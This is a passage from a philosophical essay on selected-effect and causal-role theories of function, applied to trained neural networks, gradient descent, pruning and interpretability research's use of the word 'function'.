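Requiring copies excludes the small rock, but Godfrey-Smith saw that it also excludes cases that Wright's formula handled well. The philosopher Fred Dretske had used function to explain learning. Suppose an animal's inner state indicates that food is near, and learning gives that state control over a movement because it indicates this. Wright's formula then gives the state the function of indicating food, but the state is not a copy of earlier states that did the same thing.

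Garson wants to recover such cases with his generalized selected effects theory, which defines a function of a trait as an activity that caused the trait's differential reproduction or retention in a population. Differential retention means that some members of a population last longer than others because of what they do, without copying themselves. Zebra stripes keep the same function under this theory because that function comes from differential reproduction.

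Retention matters for things like neurons, which do not have offspring but can outlast one another because of their size, shape or connections. Garson considers a group of neurons in the hippocampus. If one neuron outlasts another because of some characteristic activity, Garson holds that this is enough to give the longer-lasting neuron a new function. He says the same of trial-and-error learning, as when a baby finds that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one and so keeps crying that way.

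His main argument is that the reasons philosophers accepted the traditional theory also support his. The traditional theory explains why a part is there, allows that a part can fail to perform its function, and mostly agrees with what biologists say. If a theory based on a history of retention can do the same, he thinks it is arbitrary to insist on copying.

Stones again pose a problem. On a beach, soft stones wear away and hard ones remain because they are hard. But nobody thinks that a stone's hardness is for resisting erosion, or that something has gone wrong with a stone that erodes anyway.

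In earlier work, such as *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson relied on the words "in a population" to exclude cases like rocks on a beach. He argued that members of a population affect one another's chances of surviving or lasting, whereas one rock does not wear away faster because another wears away slowly. Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile do affect one another, because the waves grind them together and the hard ones wear down the soft ones. Garson replied that each member of a population must interact with many others, while a rock in a pile touches only its neighbours. Critics then described rocks that do interact with many others. Peter Schulte imagined rocks smashing into one another as they roll down a mountain, and Brandon Conley imagined them in a rock tumbler.

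In the 2024 article Garson gives up trying to solve the problem by the amount of interaction and looks at its kind. Schulte had suggested that members of a population must compete, so that one harms another's chances by doing what improves its own. A hard rock gains nothing by grinding a soft one and even wears itself down. Garson thinks this is nearly right but still too broad, since an animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it may harm the others without competing with them. He also sees no reason to leave out cooperation. On his final definition, a population is a collection of individuals such that:

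- they are of the same type;
- they affect one another's prospects of persisting, surviving or reproducing; and
- they do this because each one's use of some common resource affects how well the others can use it.

Animals around a water hole meet these conditions for being a population, whether they push one another aside or help one another to drink. Tumbling rocks share no resource, so they are not a population and their hardness has no function.

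The reply works for rocks, but Pierrick Bourrat objects that biologists use "population" in several ways and that Garson simply chose one that suited him. Bourrat cites the biologist Richard Lewontin's case of two strains of bacteria that multiply at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other. Lewontin regards this as natural selection. On Garson's definition the bacteria are not a population, so it seems that whatever makes one strain multiply faster has no function, although the traditional theory could easily give it one. Garson answers that functions should not depend on anyone's interests, and that whether individuals affect one another is a fact about the world, whereas the investigator chooses a boundary such as "the wolves of Idaho". This is a good reason to want some condition of this kind, but it does not resolve the problem Lewontin's case raises.

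Conley thinks that Garson did not need to extend the theory, because the brain evolved mechanisms that prune connections between neurons, and a connection that survives pruning can therefore have a derived function in Millikan's sense. Garson responds that requiring reproduction does not rule out trivial cases either. Clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, and Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones, but neither crystals nor bearings get functions in this way.

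*Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (2023) makes a different objection, that retention explains less than reproduction does. Reproduction can explain how a trait spread through a population, while retention explains only how a particular individual lasted longer than others. Whether this is a serious loss depends on what needs explaining. We usually want to know why zebras in general have stripes, but with a neuron in one brain or a component in one network, we often want to know only why that one is still there.

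Dussault (2026), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition*, criticises the condition that members be of the same type. He argues that the condition is either arbitrary or, on a more principled reading, allows competition between species to create functions. He would instead require that selection favoured a thing because of some service it provides.

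### Whether selection explains too little

García-Valdecasas and Deacon reject the whole approach, but some of their objections concern only what they call "bare" versions of the theory, which require just that organisms inherited the trait. Animals inherit the red colour of heart muscle as reliably as its ability to pump, so a bare version can't explain why only pumping is a function. Neander's definition and Buller's weak theory avoid this problem because they require that the effect contributed to the fitness of earlier animals. The heart's red colour never did, so it isn't a function on either account.

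Their other objections apply to every version, including Garson's. They argue that natural selection is a passive filter that lets some traits through and blocks others but does no physical work. Organisms do the work of staying alive, and they must produce a surplus of offspring, antibodies or connections between neurons before there is anything to filter. Selection therefore preserves things that already work, and they work because of the benefit they bring. A mutation that helps the first animal to have it is useful before selection can favour it.

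Critics also see a regress in the selected-effect account. If the heart's function today depends on what earlier hearts did, and what those hearts did counts as functional only because of still earlier hearts, the explanation never reaches a starting point.

The regress seems avoidable. A defender of selected effects can say that the first hearts moved blood and that this helped their owners, without saying that moving blood was already their function. It became their function once it helped explain why later hearts existed. The complaint about work is harder to dismiss, but it may point to an omission in the theory rather than an error. The theory is meant to explain why hearts are there, and a physiologist can explain how they work.

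García-Valdecasas and Deacon propose that a function is work an organism does continually to counteract the tendency of everything in it to break down. For example, a mammal keeps its body warm as heat escapes from its skin. This definition does not depend on history, but it would be difficult to apply to a neural network, whose components do nothing to keep the network in existence.

### Swampman and a network made by luck

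If functions depend on history, two things that are exactly alike can differ in function. Millikan asks the reader to imagine that scattered molecules come together by accident and form the reader's exact double. The double's heart pumps, but it is not a copy of earlier hearts and nothing with a function produced it, so pumping is not its proper function. When the double scratches an itch, the scratching has no proper function either. Philosophers usually call such a creature Swampman, after Donald Davidson's similar story about a duplicate that forms in a swamp. Many people find it obvious that Swampman's heart is for pumping. On Cummins's account, pumping is its function relative to the usual analysis of circulation.

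The small network with two hidden units can also have a double. Suppose the weights v1 and v2 can each take only the 21 values from −1.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and training ends with v1 at 1.0 and v2 at 0. Someone else builds the same network and draws both weights at random, with every value equally likely. The chance of drawing the trained pair is 1 in 441 (21 × 21).

When this happens, the two networks give the same output for every input, and any experiment on one gives the same result on the other. In both, the connection with weight v1 has the causal-role function of passing on what h1 carries. This may also be a selected-effect function in the trained network, if training counts as selection, but it can't be one in the lucky network, because no earlier effect of the connection helped produce its weight.

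Millikan accepts the equivalent conclusion about the double. She compares its heart to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. In practice, what a thing can do now is a reliable sign that it has proper functions, because nothing remotely as complex as a human being has ever come about without the right kind of history. But its current abilities don't give it those functions, just as turning litmus paper red is a reliable sign of an acid but isn't what makes it one. Her argument doesn't depend on the double being unlikely, and she would say the same if one really existed.

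How reliably good performance indicates that a network was adjusted depends heavily on the network's size. If each weight can take 21 values, randomly drawn weights will exactly match those of a given two-weight network about once in 441 draws. With a thousand such weights, the chance of an exact match is 1 in 21 to the power of 1,000, a number with more than 1,300 digits. Anyone who finds a large network that works well can therefore be sure that it has some history of adjustment, but they can't tell from the weights alone which effects of which components that history favoured.

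A second reply drops the requirement of an actual history. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a blog post by Abram Demski, is mainly about what gives thoughts their meaning, but its distinction between historical and structural optimization also applies here. Something is historically optimized if an optimizer, such as evolution or gradient descent, actually shaped it. It is structurally optimized if we can predict many of its features well by supposing that something optimized it. Swampman is structurally optimized, and so, presumably, is the lucky network. However, the structural view also has to count accidents in general. Drifting gas particles have probably spelled out "1+1=2" for an instant somewhere in the universe, and on this view that pattern means something. Demski regards the choice between the two views as open.

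Demski also suggests that Swampman might soon have meaningful thoughts, because his brain would start to adjust them as he looked around. The lucky network's components might begin to acquire a history if someone trained it further, but they would not in ordinary use, because its weights stay fixed.

If someone draws hundreds of networks at random, tests each one and keeps the one that works, that network is there because of its outputs as well as luck. A copy of a trained network's weights on another computer comes from an original that did something useful, so on Millikan's definition its components could inherit whatever proper functions the original's components had. All of these networks could have identical weights, and a researcher who had only the weights could not tell them apart.

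## Whether training by gradient descent counts as selection

A trained network and an identical one whose weights arose by chance have different histories. This difference affects what their parts are for only if training is a kind of selection, or something close enough to it. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent as a selective force that strengthens error-reducing weight patterns, much as natural selection refines the traits of a population. But a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *optimisation selective versus predictive* doubts that gradient descent is selective, because the post's other examples of selective processes all involve variation.

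### A training run with two weights

Suppose v1 and v2, the output weights of the small network, both start at 0.2. In each round of training the network sees one case with only x1 on, where the target is 1, and one with only x2 on, where the target is 0. The error in each case is ½(output − target)². Gradient descent finds the slope of this error with respect to each weight, multiplies it by a learning rate, which we can set at 0.5, and subtracts the result from the weight. For a weight v attached to a hidden unit h, this gives

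new v = old v − 0.5 × (output − target) × h.

When only x1 is on in the first round, h1 is 1 and the output is 0.2. This is 0.8 too low, so v1 rises by 0.4. v2 stays the same because h2 is 0. When only x2 is on, the output is 0.2 too high, so v2 falls by 0.1. Each round halves the difference between each weight and the value it is approaching.

| Round | v1 | Error when only x1 is on | v2 | Error when only x2 is on |
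|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00125 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.0003 |

Each weight change depends on how the hidden unit affects the error. The weight v1 rose because h1 was 1 when the output was too low. If h1 had always output 0, v1 would have stayed at 0.2 throughout training. The weight on any other unit that never switches on would also stay unchanged, and its presence at the end of training would not be due to any effect it had.

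The slope measures how the error would change if the weight were slightly different, not how useful the weight has been so far. Suppose v1 had started at −0.2. The connection would then have been harmful, because the error when only x1 is on would have been 0.72, compared with 0.5 without the connection. Natural selection tends to eliminate harmful variants, but gradient descent would have made this connection helpful by moving v1 from −0.2 to 0.4, then 0.7, then 0.85.

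### Effects that explain a weight

According to Wright's formula, a part's function is an effect that explains why the part is there. This training run fits the formula easily. The weight v1 is near 1 because at that value the connection passes on x1 and keeps the error low. The weight v2 is near 0 because larger values caused errors, and at that value it keeps the output near 0 when only x2 is on. Preventing errors on that input may therefore be v2's function.

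This does not give h2 a function. Training neither put h2 in the network nor kept it there, and h2 only carried the signal that made a larger v2 harmful. But training did not put h1 there either. It changed only the output weights, so h1 would still be in the network copying x1 even if copying x1 had been useless.

An example in McClamrock's *Functional Analysis and Etiology* (1993) suggests what training can explain about h1. A screw on his car's carburettor adjusts the engine's idle speed. The carmaker bought its screws from another company, which had already chosen the number of threads per inch for its own reasons. The screw's function explains why it is where it is in the engine, but not why anyone made it or gave it those threads. Similarly, training explains why h1 has a strong connection to the output, but not why h1 exists or copies x1. In most real networks, training explains more,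 because it also sets the weights that determine what each hidden unit responds to.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that training gives functions to the features of a network. One of his examples is AlexNet, which assigns pictures to 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activation comes to accompany pictures of pandas, and training tends to preserve the weights that lead from this pattern to the answer "panda". Butlin holds that a feature's function is the effect that caused training to stabilise it.

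Butlin knows that Wright's formula also fits the leaking hose, so he does not rely on it. He follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who treats natural selection and learning from feedback as two separate sources of function. Both can build up complex adaptations over time, and both help a system bring about outcomes reliably. Butlin adds that learning procedures have their own functions, which come from evolution or designers.

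"Stabilise" has to mean more than "leave in place", or the idle unit's weight would have a function too. One test, which goes beyond what Butlin says, is to change a weight and continue training. If someone reduced v1 to 0.5, the next round would raise it to 0.75 and later rounds would bring it closer to 1, whereas training would leave a change to the idle unit's weight in place.

### Copies and competitors

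On this view, training can create functions without being selection. Butlin himself says the analogy with natural selection is imperfect, because learning acts on a single system rather than a population. The stricter definitions of function require selection, and most also require copying.

Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, asks whether learning meets a definition of selection by David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn. They require repeated cycles in which things make copies of themselves, the copies vary, and their interaction with the environment causes some to leave more copies than others. Kingsbury allows the copying to be fairly loose. For B to be a copy or descendant of A, at least three things must be true:

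1. A and B have some properties in common;
2. A causes B to exist; and
3. B would lack some of these shared properties if A had lacked them.

Gradient descent seems to meet these conditions, though Kingsbury does not apply them to it. Each update preserves nearly all of the network's properties, the earlier version helps produce the later one, and different weights before the update would have led to different weights after it. Kingsbury points out that the conditions are not sufficient for copying, because last week's food can give someone the energy to find this week's food without being its ancestor. Still, it is reasonable to think of a training run as a line of descent.

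A training run lacks competition. Each version of the network has exactly one successor, however well it performs, so no version leaves more descendants than another.

Kingsbury thinks trial-and-error learning may sometimes be selection, as when a gardener tests several ideas about growing tomatoes, abandons those that fail and modifies those that do well. Reading in a book that Paris is the capital of France is not selection, because the reader need not have considered any other city. Gradient descent resembles reading the book in one important respect, because it never tests rival weights. The target provides the right answer, and the slope gives the direction in which to change each weight.

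Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, agrees that only some learning is selection. He counts operant conditioning as selection because an animal tries various behaviours and repeats those that bring a reward. Reinforcement learning looks similar, since a machine tries different outputs and receives rewards for some of them. These outputs vary and compete, but the network's weights may still change by small calculated steps.

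A proof by Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, may make the difference between calculating a change and trying one out seem unimportant. The proof concerns a procedure that makes a small random change to every weight in a network and then checks the error. If the error has not risen, the procedure keeps the change. If the error has risen by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βd), where the number β sets how strict the procedure is, and otherwise restores the old weights.

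Suppose v1 is 0.2 and only x1 is on. A random rise of 0.1 would reduce the error from 0.32 to 0.245, so the procedure would keep it. A fall of 0.1 would increase the error to 0.405, and if β is 10 the procedure would keep that change about 43 percent of the time. Whitelam and colleagues prove that, as the random changes become very small, the weights move as they would under gradient descent with added random noise. Averaging over many runs cancels the noise and leaves only gradient descent. The procedure needs only one network at a time, though it compares two versions of that network at each step.

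This result does not make gradient descent a form of selection, at least for people who think that functions depend on history. Two processes can lead to the same weights on average even though only one of them tries out variants, just as the trained network has the same weights as the one that got them by chance.

The random procedure looks more like selection than gradient descent does, but it links each weight less reliably to its effects. It therefore also reveals less about what each weight is for. Because the procedure accepts or rejects all the changes together, a good change can bring a bad one with it. If v1 rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and v2 rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the total error over both cases falls from 0.34 to about 0.28, so the procedure keeps both changes even though the change to v2 made the network worse. Gradient descent would have lowered v2, because it calculates a separate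 slope for each weight.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, makes the broader claim that natural selection and gradient descent share a mathematical structure. He begins with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which divides any change in the average value of a trait into two parts:

change in average θ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ).

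Here θ is the value of the trait and w is relative fitness, or how much more common each type becomes. The covariance, Cov(w, θ), is the change due to types with certain values becoming more common. The average, E(w Δθ), is the change due to the values themselves changing.

Suppose half the networks in a collection have v1 at 0.2 and half have it at 0.6, and someone deletes the half with the lower value. The average rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and all of that rise comes from the covariance. Now suppose there is only one network and training moves its v1 from 0.2 to 0.6. A single network has no variation, so the covariance is zero and the whole rise comes from a change in the value itself. If we apply the equation directly like this, gradient descent involves no selection.

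Frank instead lets the variation in the population shrink towards zero, so that the statistical relation between fitness and the trait becomes an ordinary slope. He then treats a step of gradient descent as the counterpart of the covariance. This is a legitimate way to compare the two processes. But Frank describes his law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so gradient descent can fit the law without any network having a history of selection.

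### What could serve as the population

If selection needs a population, the most obvious candidate is the set of components inside a network. Garson requires only that some members of a population last longer than others because of what they do, and that they affect one another through a shared resource. The members don't have to be copied. He does not discuss artificial networks, but a network's remaining error might serve as the shared resource.

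In the small network, h1 and h2 are never on together, so v1 and v2 do not affect each other. But suppose we add a hidden unit h3 that also copies x1, with an output weight v3 that starts at 0.2. When x1 is on, the output is 0.4, which is 0.6 too low, so both weights rise by 0.3. Each is then 0.5, the output is exactly 1, and neither weight changes again. Without h3, v1 would have continued towards 1. Each connection leaves less error for the other to correct, much as one animal drinking at a water hole leaves less water for the rest.

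Gradient descent changed the strength of both connections but removed neither. They fit Garson's definition only if becoming stronger counts as lasting longer, which stretches the idea of retention a good deal.

Selection might also occur among whole training runs. Developers who train the same network from several random starting points and keep the most accurate result are choosing among variants. But this choice may explain very little about the components. In the small network, ten rounds of training reduce any difference in the starting value of v1 by a factor of 1,024, so the runs would end with almost the same v1. Gradient descent, rather than the developers' choice, would explain why v1 is near 1 in every run.

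Frank notes that Adam, a variation on gradient descent, combines information from earlier steps, and he regards the sequence of past weights as a population spread over time. But these earlier versions of the network do not compete, and each is replaced by the next even if the next is worse. Developers can make a real choice later by comparing checkpoints, the copies saved during training, and keeping the best one. But they are choosing a whole network, and a component can be credited with the result only if it made that checkpoint better than the others.

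Models that people copy and modify come closest to satisfying the strict definitions. After a developer releases a model, other people can copy it, fine-tune the copies by training them further on narrower material, and then copy the most useful versions again. This involves copying, variation and differences in how often people copy each version. If people copied one version because a component made it more useful than the others, later copies of that component could have a direct proper function in Millikan's sense.

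However, many components may be nearly the same in every version. Such components have no competing variants, so this process does not select them, though they might still have functions under Buller's weak theory because they are inherited and useful. A model that nobody has copied and modified has no such history.

### Trimming the set and altering the plan

Cummins argues that even natural selection cannot explain why an organism has a particular part. Many single-celled animals have a contractile vacuole, a structure that removes excess water. Freshwater species need one, but some marine species also have one, although they risk having too little water. The vacuole is almost certainly there for the same reason in both, so Cummins concludes that this reason cannot depend on what the vacuole does.

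Cummins holds that an animal has a vacuole because it inherited a genetic plan that specifies one. Mutations change plans regardless of whether the resulting part is useful. If the part is useful, animals with that plan may become more numerous, but the plan stays the same. As Cummins puts it, "natural selection cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set". The usefulness of vacuoles may explain why animals that have them still exist, but he thinks this is different from explaining why those animals have them.

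McClamrock replies that usefulness affects which plans survive for later animals to inherit, even though it does not affect which mutations occur. If a mutation produces a more efficient heart, and animals with such hearts escape predators more often, what those hearts did is part of why later animals have hearts of that type.

This seems right about types of parts, but it is less clear that selection explains why one individual has a part. Garson thinks selection can explain why stripes are common among zebras, but not why a particular zebra has them, which depends on what that zebra inherited and how it developed. He doesn't think this undermines the selected-effect account, because biologists usually ask about zebras in general.

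Gradient descent does alter the plan. When v2 causes an error, the error changes v2 in that same network. Cummins also denies that natural selection is a form of negative feedback, because an organism's success or failure cannot change the characteristics it inherited. Gradient descent is negative feedback in this sense. McClamrock says in a brief aside that what a part does might affect the structure of the same individual in cases of learning or training.

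Gradient descent changes one network directly instead of choosing among several, so the trimming argument does not apply to it, and it fails the strict definitions of selection. This is also why it can explain why an individual network has a certain weight, while natural selection may be unable to explain why an individual zebra has stripes.

People who accept selected-effect functions because they explain why a part is there have good reason to accept functions that come from gradient descent. Others may insist on selection among rivals, but one of the main reasons for this requirement was to avoid giving functions to things like rocks and clouds, which, unlike weights in training, do not change in response to a measure of how well they have done. It seems more reasonable to accept that training can give functions to weights, while admitting that this extends the selected-effect account.

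### Pruning

Some procedures do trim a set of components. Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, trained small networks and then deleted the least useful units, partly to understand what the remaining ones did. They defined the relevance of a unit as

error without the unit − error with the unit.

Measuring this directly would require running through all the training examples again for each unit. Instead, they estimated it by assigning each unit a coefficient that is 1 when the unit works normally and 0 when it is silent. The slope of the error with respect to this coefficient, taken at 1, gives an estimate of how the error would change if the coefficient were set to 0. They used the absolute error rather than the squared error because the slope of the squared error is almost zero once the output is close to the target.

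They trained the network until its outputs were close enough to the targets, estimated the relevance of each unit, deleted the least relevant one, and repeated the process. They point out that deleting whole units this way is not gradient descent.

After three rounds of training in the small network, v1 is 0.9 and v2 is 0.025. Without h1, the size of the error when only x1 is on would rise from 0.1 to 1, so the relevance of h1 is 0.9. Without h2, the error when only x2 is on would fall from 0.025 to 0, so the relevance of h2 is −0.025. The procedure would delete h2, and the network would then contain h1 because h1 carries x1 to the output and so lowers the error. Deletion would thus give h1 itself a history of selection, whereas gradient descent on the output weights gave one, at most, to its connection to the output.

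Pruning of this kind also fits Garson's definition fairly well. The units are of the same type, and some last longer than others because of what they do. They compete for a limited number of places, since the procedure deletes whichever unit has the lowest score. If it instead deleted every unit below a fixed score, the units would not compete for places, and it would be less clear that they formed a population.

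Pruning and gradient descent can favour different things. In one of Mozer and Smolensky's tests, the first of four inputs was enough to give the right answer every time, while the others had correlations of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with that answer. After training, the weights from the four inputs were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, roughly following the correlations, but only the first input had more than a negligible relevance. The second and third presumably gained their weights because they helped to lower the error before the network had learned to rely on the first. Pruning would remove these two inputs, even though gradient descent left their weights in place.

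In another test, the network had to sort pictures of trains using seven features, although either of two pairs of features was enough. The procedure found one of these pairs in all 100 runs, while random deletion would find one 9.5 percent of the time.

Even with pruning, a unit's survival does not always show that it was more useful than the units deleted. Suppose h1 and h3 both copy x1 and each has an output weight of 0.5. They have equal relevance, so the procedure would have to delete one arbitrarily, and further training would then raise the other's weight to 1. The remaining unit would be useful, but greater usefulness would not explain why it survived. Such cases may be common, since Mozer and Smolensky found that networks often still performed well enough after losing a hidden unit, even without more training.

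Some methods fall between pruning and ordinary gradient descent. Mozer and Smolensky mention earlier work that added a penalty to the error so that unnecessary weights would shrink. With a penalty on large weights, the idle unit's weight would fall towards 0, while v1 would settle a little below 1, where any further reduction in error would be offset by a larger penalty. This is still gradient descent on a single network, but a weight now stays large only if it continues to be useful.

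### What designers intend

Networks are artefacts, so their parts might instead get functions from what people want them to do, as the upright piece of a sundial does. Designers put attention heads in language models to move information between positions in the text, which gives every head that general function. But they usually don't intend a particular head to move any specific information.

The people who build a network also have a purpose for it as a whole, but this does not automatically give each part a function. For example, h2 belongs to a network that people built to produce certain outputs, but it does not help produce them. Kingsbury makes a similar point about wholes. If parts from various devices came together by accident and could open cans, each part might have a function, but the whole would not be for opening cans.

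A designer's purpose can still determine which capacity we should explain. If that capacity is producing the right outputs, h1 has a causal-role function and h2 does not, but identifying that function does not explain why h1 is there.

Millikan's derived functions might connect the designer's purpose to the history of a component. Engineers use gradient descent to lower the error, and gradient descent does this by producing weights such as v1. If the training procedure has the function of lowering the error, v1 could have a derived function even though it had no rivals and is not a copy of anything. Conley makes a similar suggestion about connections that survive pruning in the brain.

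The difficulty is that every weight produced by training would seem to have the same function, lowering the error. Artiga's discussion of the chameleon suggests how to identify more specific functions. The mechanism that changes a chameleon's colour has the function of matching the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on, so on a brown branch it is supposed to make the skin brown. Similarly, gradient descent might have the function of fitting the weights to whatever examples it receives. For the small network's examples, this means making v1 pass on x1 and v2 block x2.

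But fitting the examples may not be what the designers wanted. Artiga discusses an argument by the philosopher Carolyn Price. One mouse falls ill after eating a poisonous plant and learns to avoid it. Another falls ill after eating blackberries contaminated by acid rain and learns to avoid blackberries, although they are the most nutritious fruit in its diet. Price argues that because both mice learn by the same process, the process alone cannot explain why only the second has made a mistake.

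The same kind of mistake can occur in a network if someone accidentally records the target for x2 as 1 instead of 0. Gradient descent works as before, but v2 now rises from 0.2 to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9. If functions depend on what training stabilised, the connection has the function of passing on x2 and performs it well. If they depend on what the designers intended, the connection has the function of blocking x2 and fails to perform it.

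## How interpretability researchers use the word function

Interpretability researchers mostly use "function" to mean what a connection contributes to the network now, rather than what training stabilised or what the designers intended. They often leave this meaning unstated, and some of their wording implies more than a present contribution.

In mathematics, a function is a rule that gives an output for every input. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who adapted Tinbergen's four questions to AI systems, use the word in both this sense and the biological one. They ask what a neural system's function is, and then what its desirable behaviour is "as a function of inputs". In the mathematical sense, h1 and h2 both have functions, since each returns the value of one input, and so does any component that contributes nothing.

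### What a functional role includes

Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps for understanding a network: splitting it into components, describing what each one does, and testing the descriptions. A description of a component's "functional role" covers what causes it to activate, what effects it has, or preferably both. To find the causes, researchers might collect the inputs that activate the component most strongly, or construct an artificial input that does so. To find the effects, they might calculate how the component changes the model's scores for possible next words, or replace its activation and see what changes.

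Neither what activates a neuron nor how it affects the output is by itself a causal-role function. Cummins requires a capacity of the whole system and an analysis that explains that capacity. "This neuron activates on French text" mentions no such capacity. "This neuron raises the score of French words" comes closer, but it describes only one of the neuron's effects. If the cause of activation is enough to establish a function, h2 in the small network has the role of detecting x2, even though the network's answers hardly depend on it. That standard is closer to Neander's minimal notion, on which a part's function is roughly what it does.

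Sharkey and colleagues want to describe what a network's components do so that they can explain a capacity of the whole network, its ability to deal with inputs it never saw in training. They think of the network as carrying out an algorithm, with different parts responsible for different steps. They treat every description as a hypothesis and test whether it makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. For example, a researcher who thinks they understand a component can predict what will happen without it, or build a replacement by hand and see whether it does the same job. None of these tests depends on how the network got its weights.

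Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay that proposed studying networks by tracing the connections between features. One of its main examples is a family of neurons in an image model called InceptionV1. The essay calls them curve detectors and gives seven arguments for the name. Four concern what makes the neurons fire:

- images constructed to make a neuron fire contain curves;
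- photographs that make it fire strongly contain curves at the expected angle;
- artificial drawings of curves also make it fire; and
- when someone rotates a picture, the neuron gradually stops firing and the next member of the family starts.

Two more arguments concern how the neurons come to respond this way. The weights leading into them form a recognisable procedure for finding curves, and the researchers produced similar neurons by setting weights by hand.

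Only the remaining argument concerns how the rest of the network uses the curve detectors' output. Later features that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces take input from the curve detectors as expected. This is the argument that gives the neurons a causal role, because it concerns what they contribute to, such as recognising a circle. Olah and colleagues conclude from all seven arguments only that curves cause the neurons to fire, that each neuron responds to curves at its own angle, and that any other causes are rare or weak. "Detector" is therefore mainly a label for what activates a neuron, though a reader could easily take it as a statement of what the neuron is for.

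### Philosophers on the parts of a network

Several philosophers have placed this research within the tradition of mechanistic explanation, to which Craver's work on roles belongs. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza 2026), a chapter on explainable AI, adopts the view that a part's function within a mechanism is the role it plays through its activities. One of its cases is a later study of the curve detectors, in which researchers worked out how the neurons fit together and rebuilt the mechanism in a blank network. The rebuilt detectors closely resembled the trained ones, so the researchers had apparently understood how the parts work together without needing to know why training produced them.

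Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, also use "function" to mean a present contribution. They say that removing neurons shows how much each contributes to "the network's overall function". They point out that finding information in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. Similarly, if someone throws block letters spelling a word into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the ripples do not represent the word.

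Both works describe causal-role functions without using the term. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define an explanation as faithful to a network, over some set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts match the network's own. The absence of history is especially clear in this definition, because an explanation that is faithful to a trained network must be equally faithful to a duplicate that arose by chance.

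Some work published as mechanistic interpretability does not go even this far. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrowest covers only research into causal mechanisms, while a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. They find that current work rarely mentions causality. A paper may therefore report only that a neuron's activity correlates with some property of the text, which does not give the neuron a function on either the causal-role or the selected-effect account. Proof that a neuron affects the output is not enough either, because, as Hu and colleagues argue, causal relevance does not establish a causal role.

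### Wording that claims more

Some purposive language in this literature is harmless. When Olah and colleagues say that a neuron is "looking for" the eyes and whiskers of a cat, we can substitute "responds to" without losing anything. They also ask why certain detectors are "useful to the network", which is an ordinary question about causal role. These detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, and they seem to help find the edges of objects, especially against a blurred background.

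Olah and colleagues suggest that a network spreads one feature across many neurons "presumably to pack more features" into the neurons it has. Here "to" presents saving space as the reason for the arrangement, and "presumably" rightly marks that reason as a guess. Studying the finished network could show that the arrangement saves space, but the sentence is true only if saving space helped bring the arrangement about.

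He and colleagues make a different mistake when they describe disabling part of a brain or a network as testing "the effect of a component's malfunction". Someone with brain damage may well have a region that can no longer do what it is for. But a researcher who sets a healthy component's activation to zero learns how the network performs without that component, not what happens when it malfunctions. The term also implies that the component had a function to begin with. After three rounds of training in the small network, silencing h2 slightly reduces the error, so it would be strange to describe this as the effect of h2 malfunctioning.

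The word is probably a loose way of saying "absence", and the experiments don't depend on it. Elsewhere, He and colleagues clearly separate the two questions when they discuss induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. Earlier researchers had argued that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. He and colleagues object that this does not explain why the heads accumulate during training, and ask whether the network's design or the training settings are responsible.

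Rabiza's chapter also moves from roles to purposes. In reply to critics who doubt that networks are mechanisms, he calls them "teleofunctional mechanisms", which have purposes or ends because people design computing systems to compute. This is reasonable for a whole network. But Rabiza also says that a network's components often develop roles the designers did not anticipate, so the designers' intentions can't give those components a purpose.

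Neuroscientists have the same difficulty, although they have worked with the idea of function for much longer. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, quotes Cummins's definition and broadly accepts a causal-role account, but also writes that functions are "more than causal roles" and that we can't avoid asking what a part of the brain is for. Mace adds that a part that fails to perform its role is dysfunctional, a claim Cummins would reject.

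Other expressions refer more openly to a component's training history. Calling a component vestigial means that it helped earlier in training but no longer does. Saying that a model learned a component "in order to" track quotation marks means that tracking them explains why the component is there. Either claim may be true, but an experiment on the finished network is not enough to establish it.

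### The ENCODE dispute

Geneticists have already argued publicly over this kind of ambiguity. In 2012, researchers on the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE), a large project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, reported that about 80 percent of the genome had a biochemical function. They counted a stretch of DNA as functional if, for example, cells copied it into RNA or particular proteins bound to it. News reports announced the end of "junk DNA", the large part of the genome that many biologists had thought served no purpose.

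According to Science News' *Reports of junk DNA’s ‘demise’ were based on junky logic*, the biologist Dan Graur and his colleagues replied to ENCODE that most comparisons between genomes put the functional share below 15 percent. They judged function by evolutionary conservation. If changes to a sequence harm an organism, natural selection tends to remove them, so the sequence stays more alike across species than it would by chance. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so ENCODE's figure amounted to roughly 2.4 billion functional letters and the critics' to fewer than 450 million. ENCODE measured how much of the genome is biochemically active, while the critics estimated how much of it selection has maintained.

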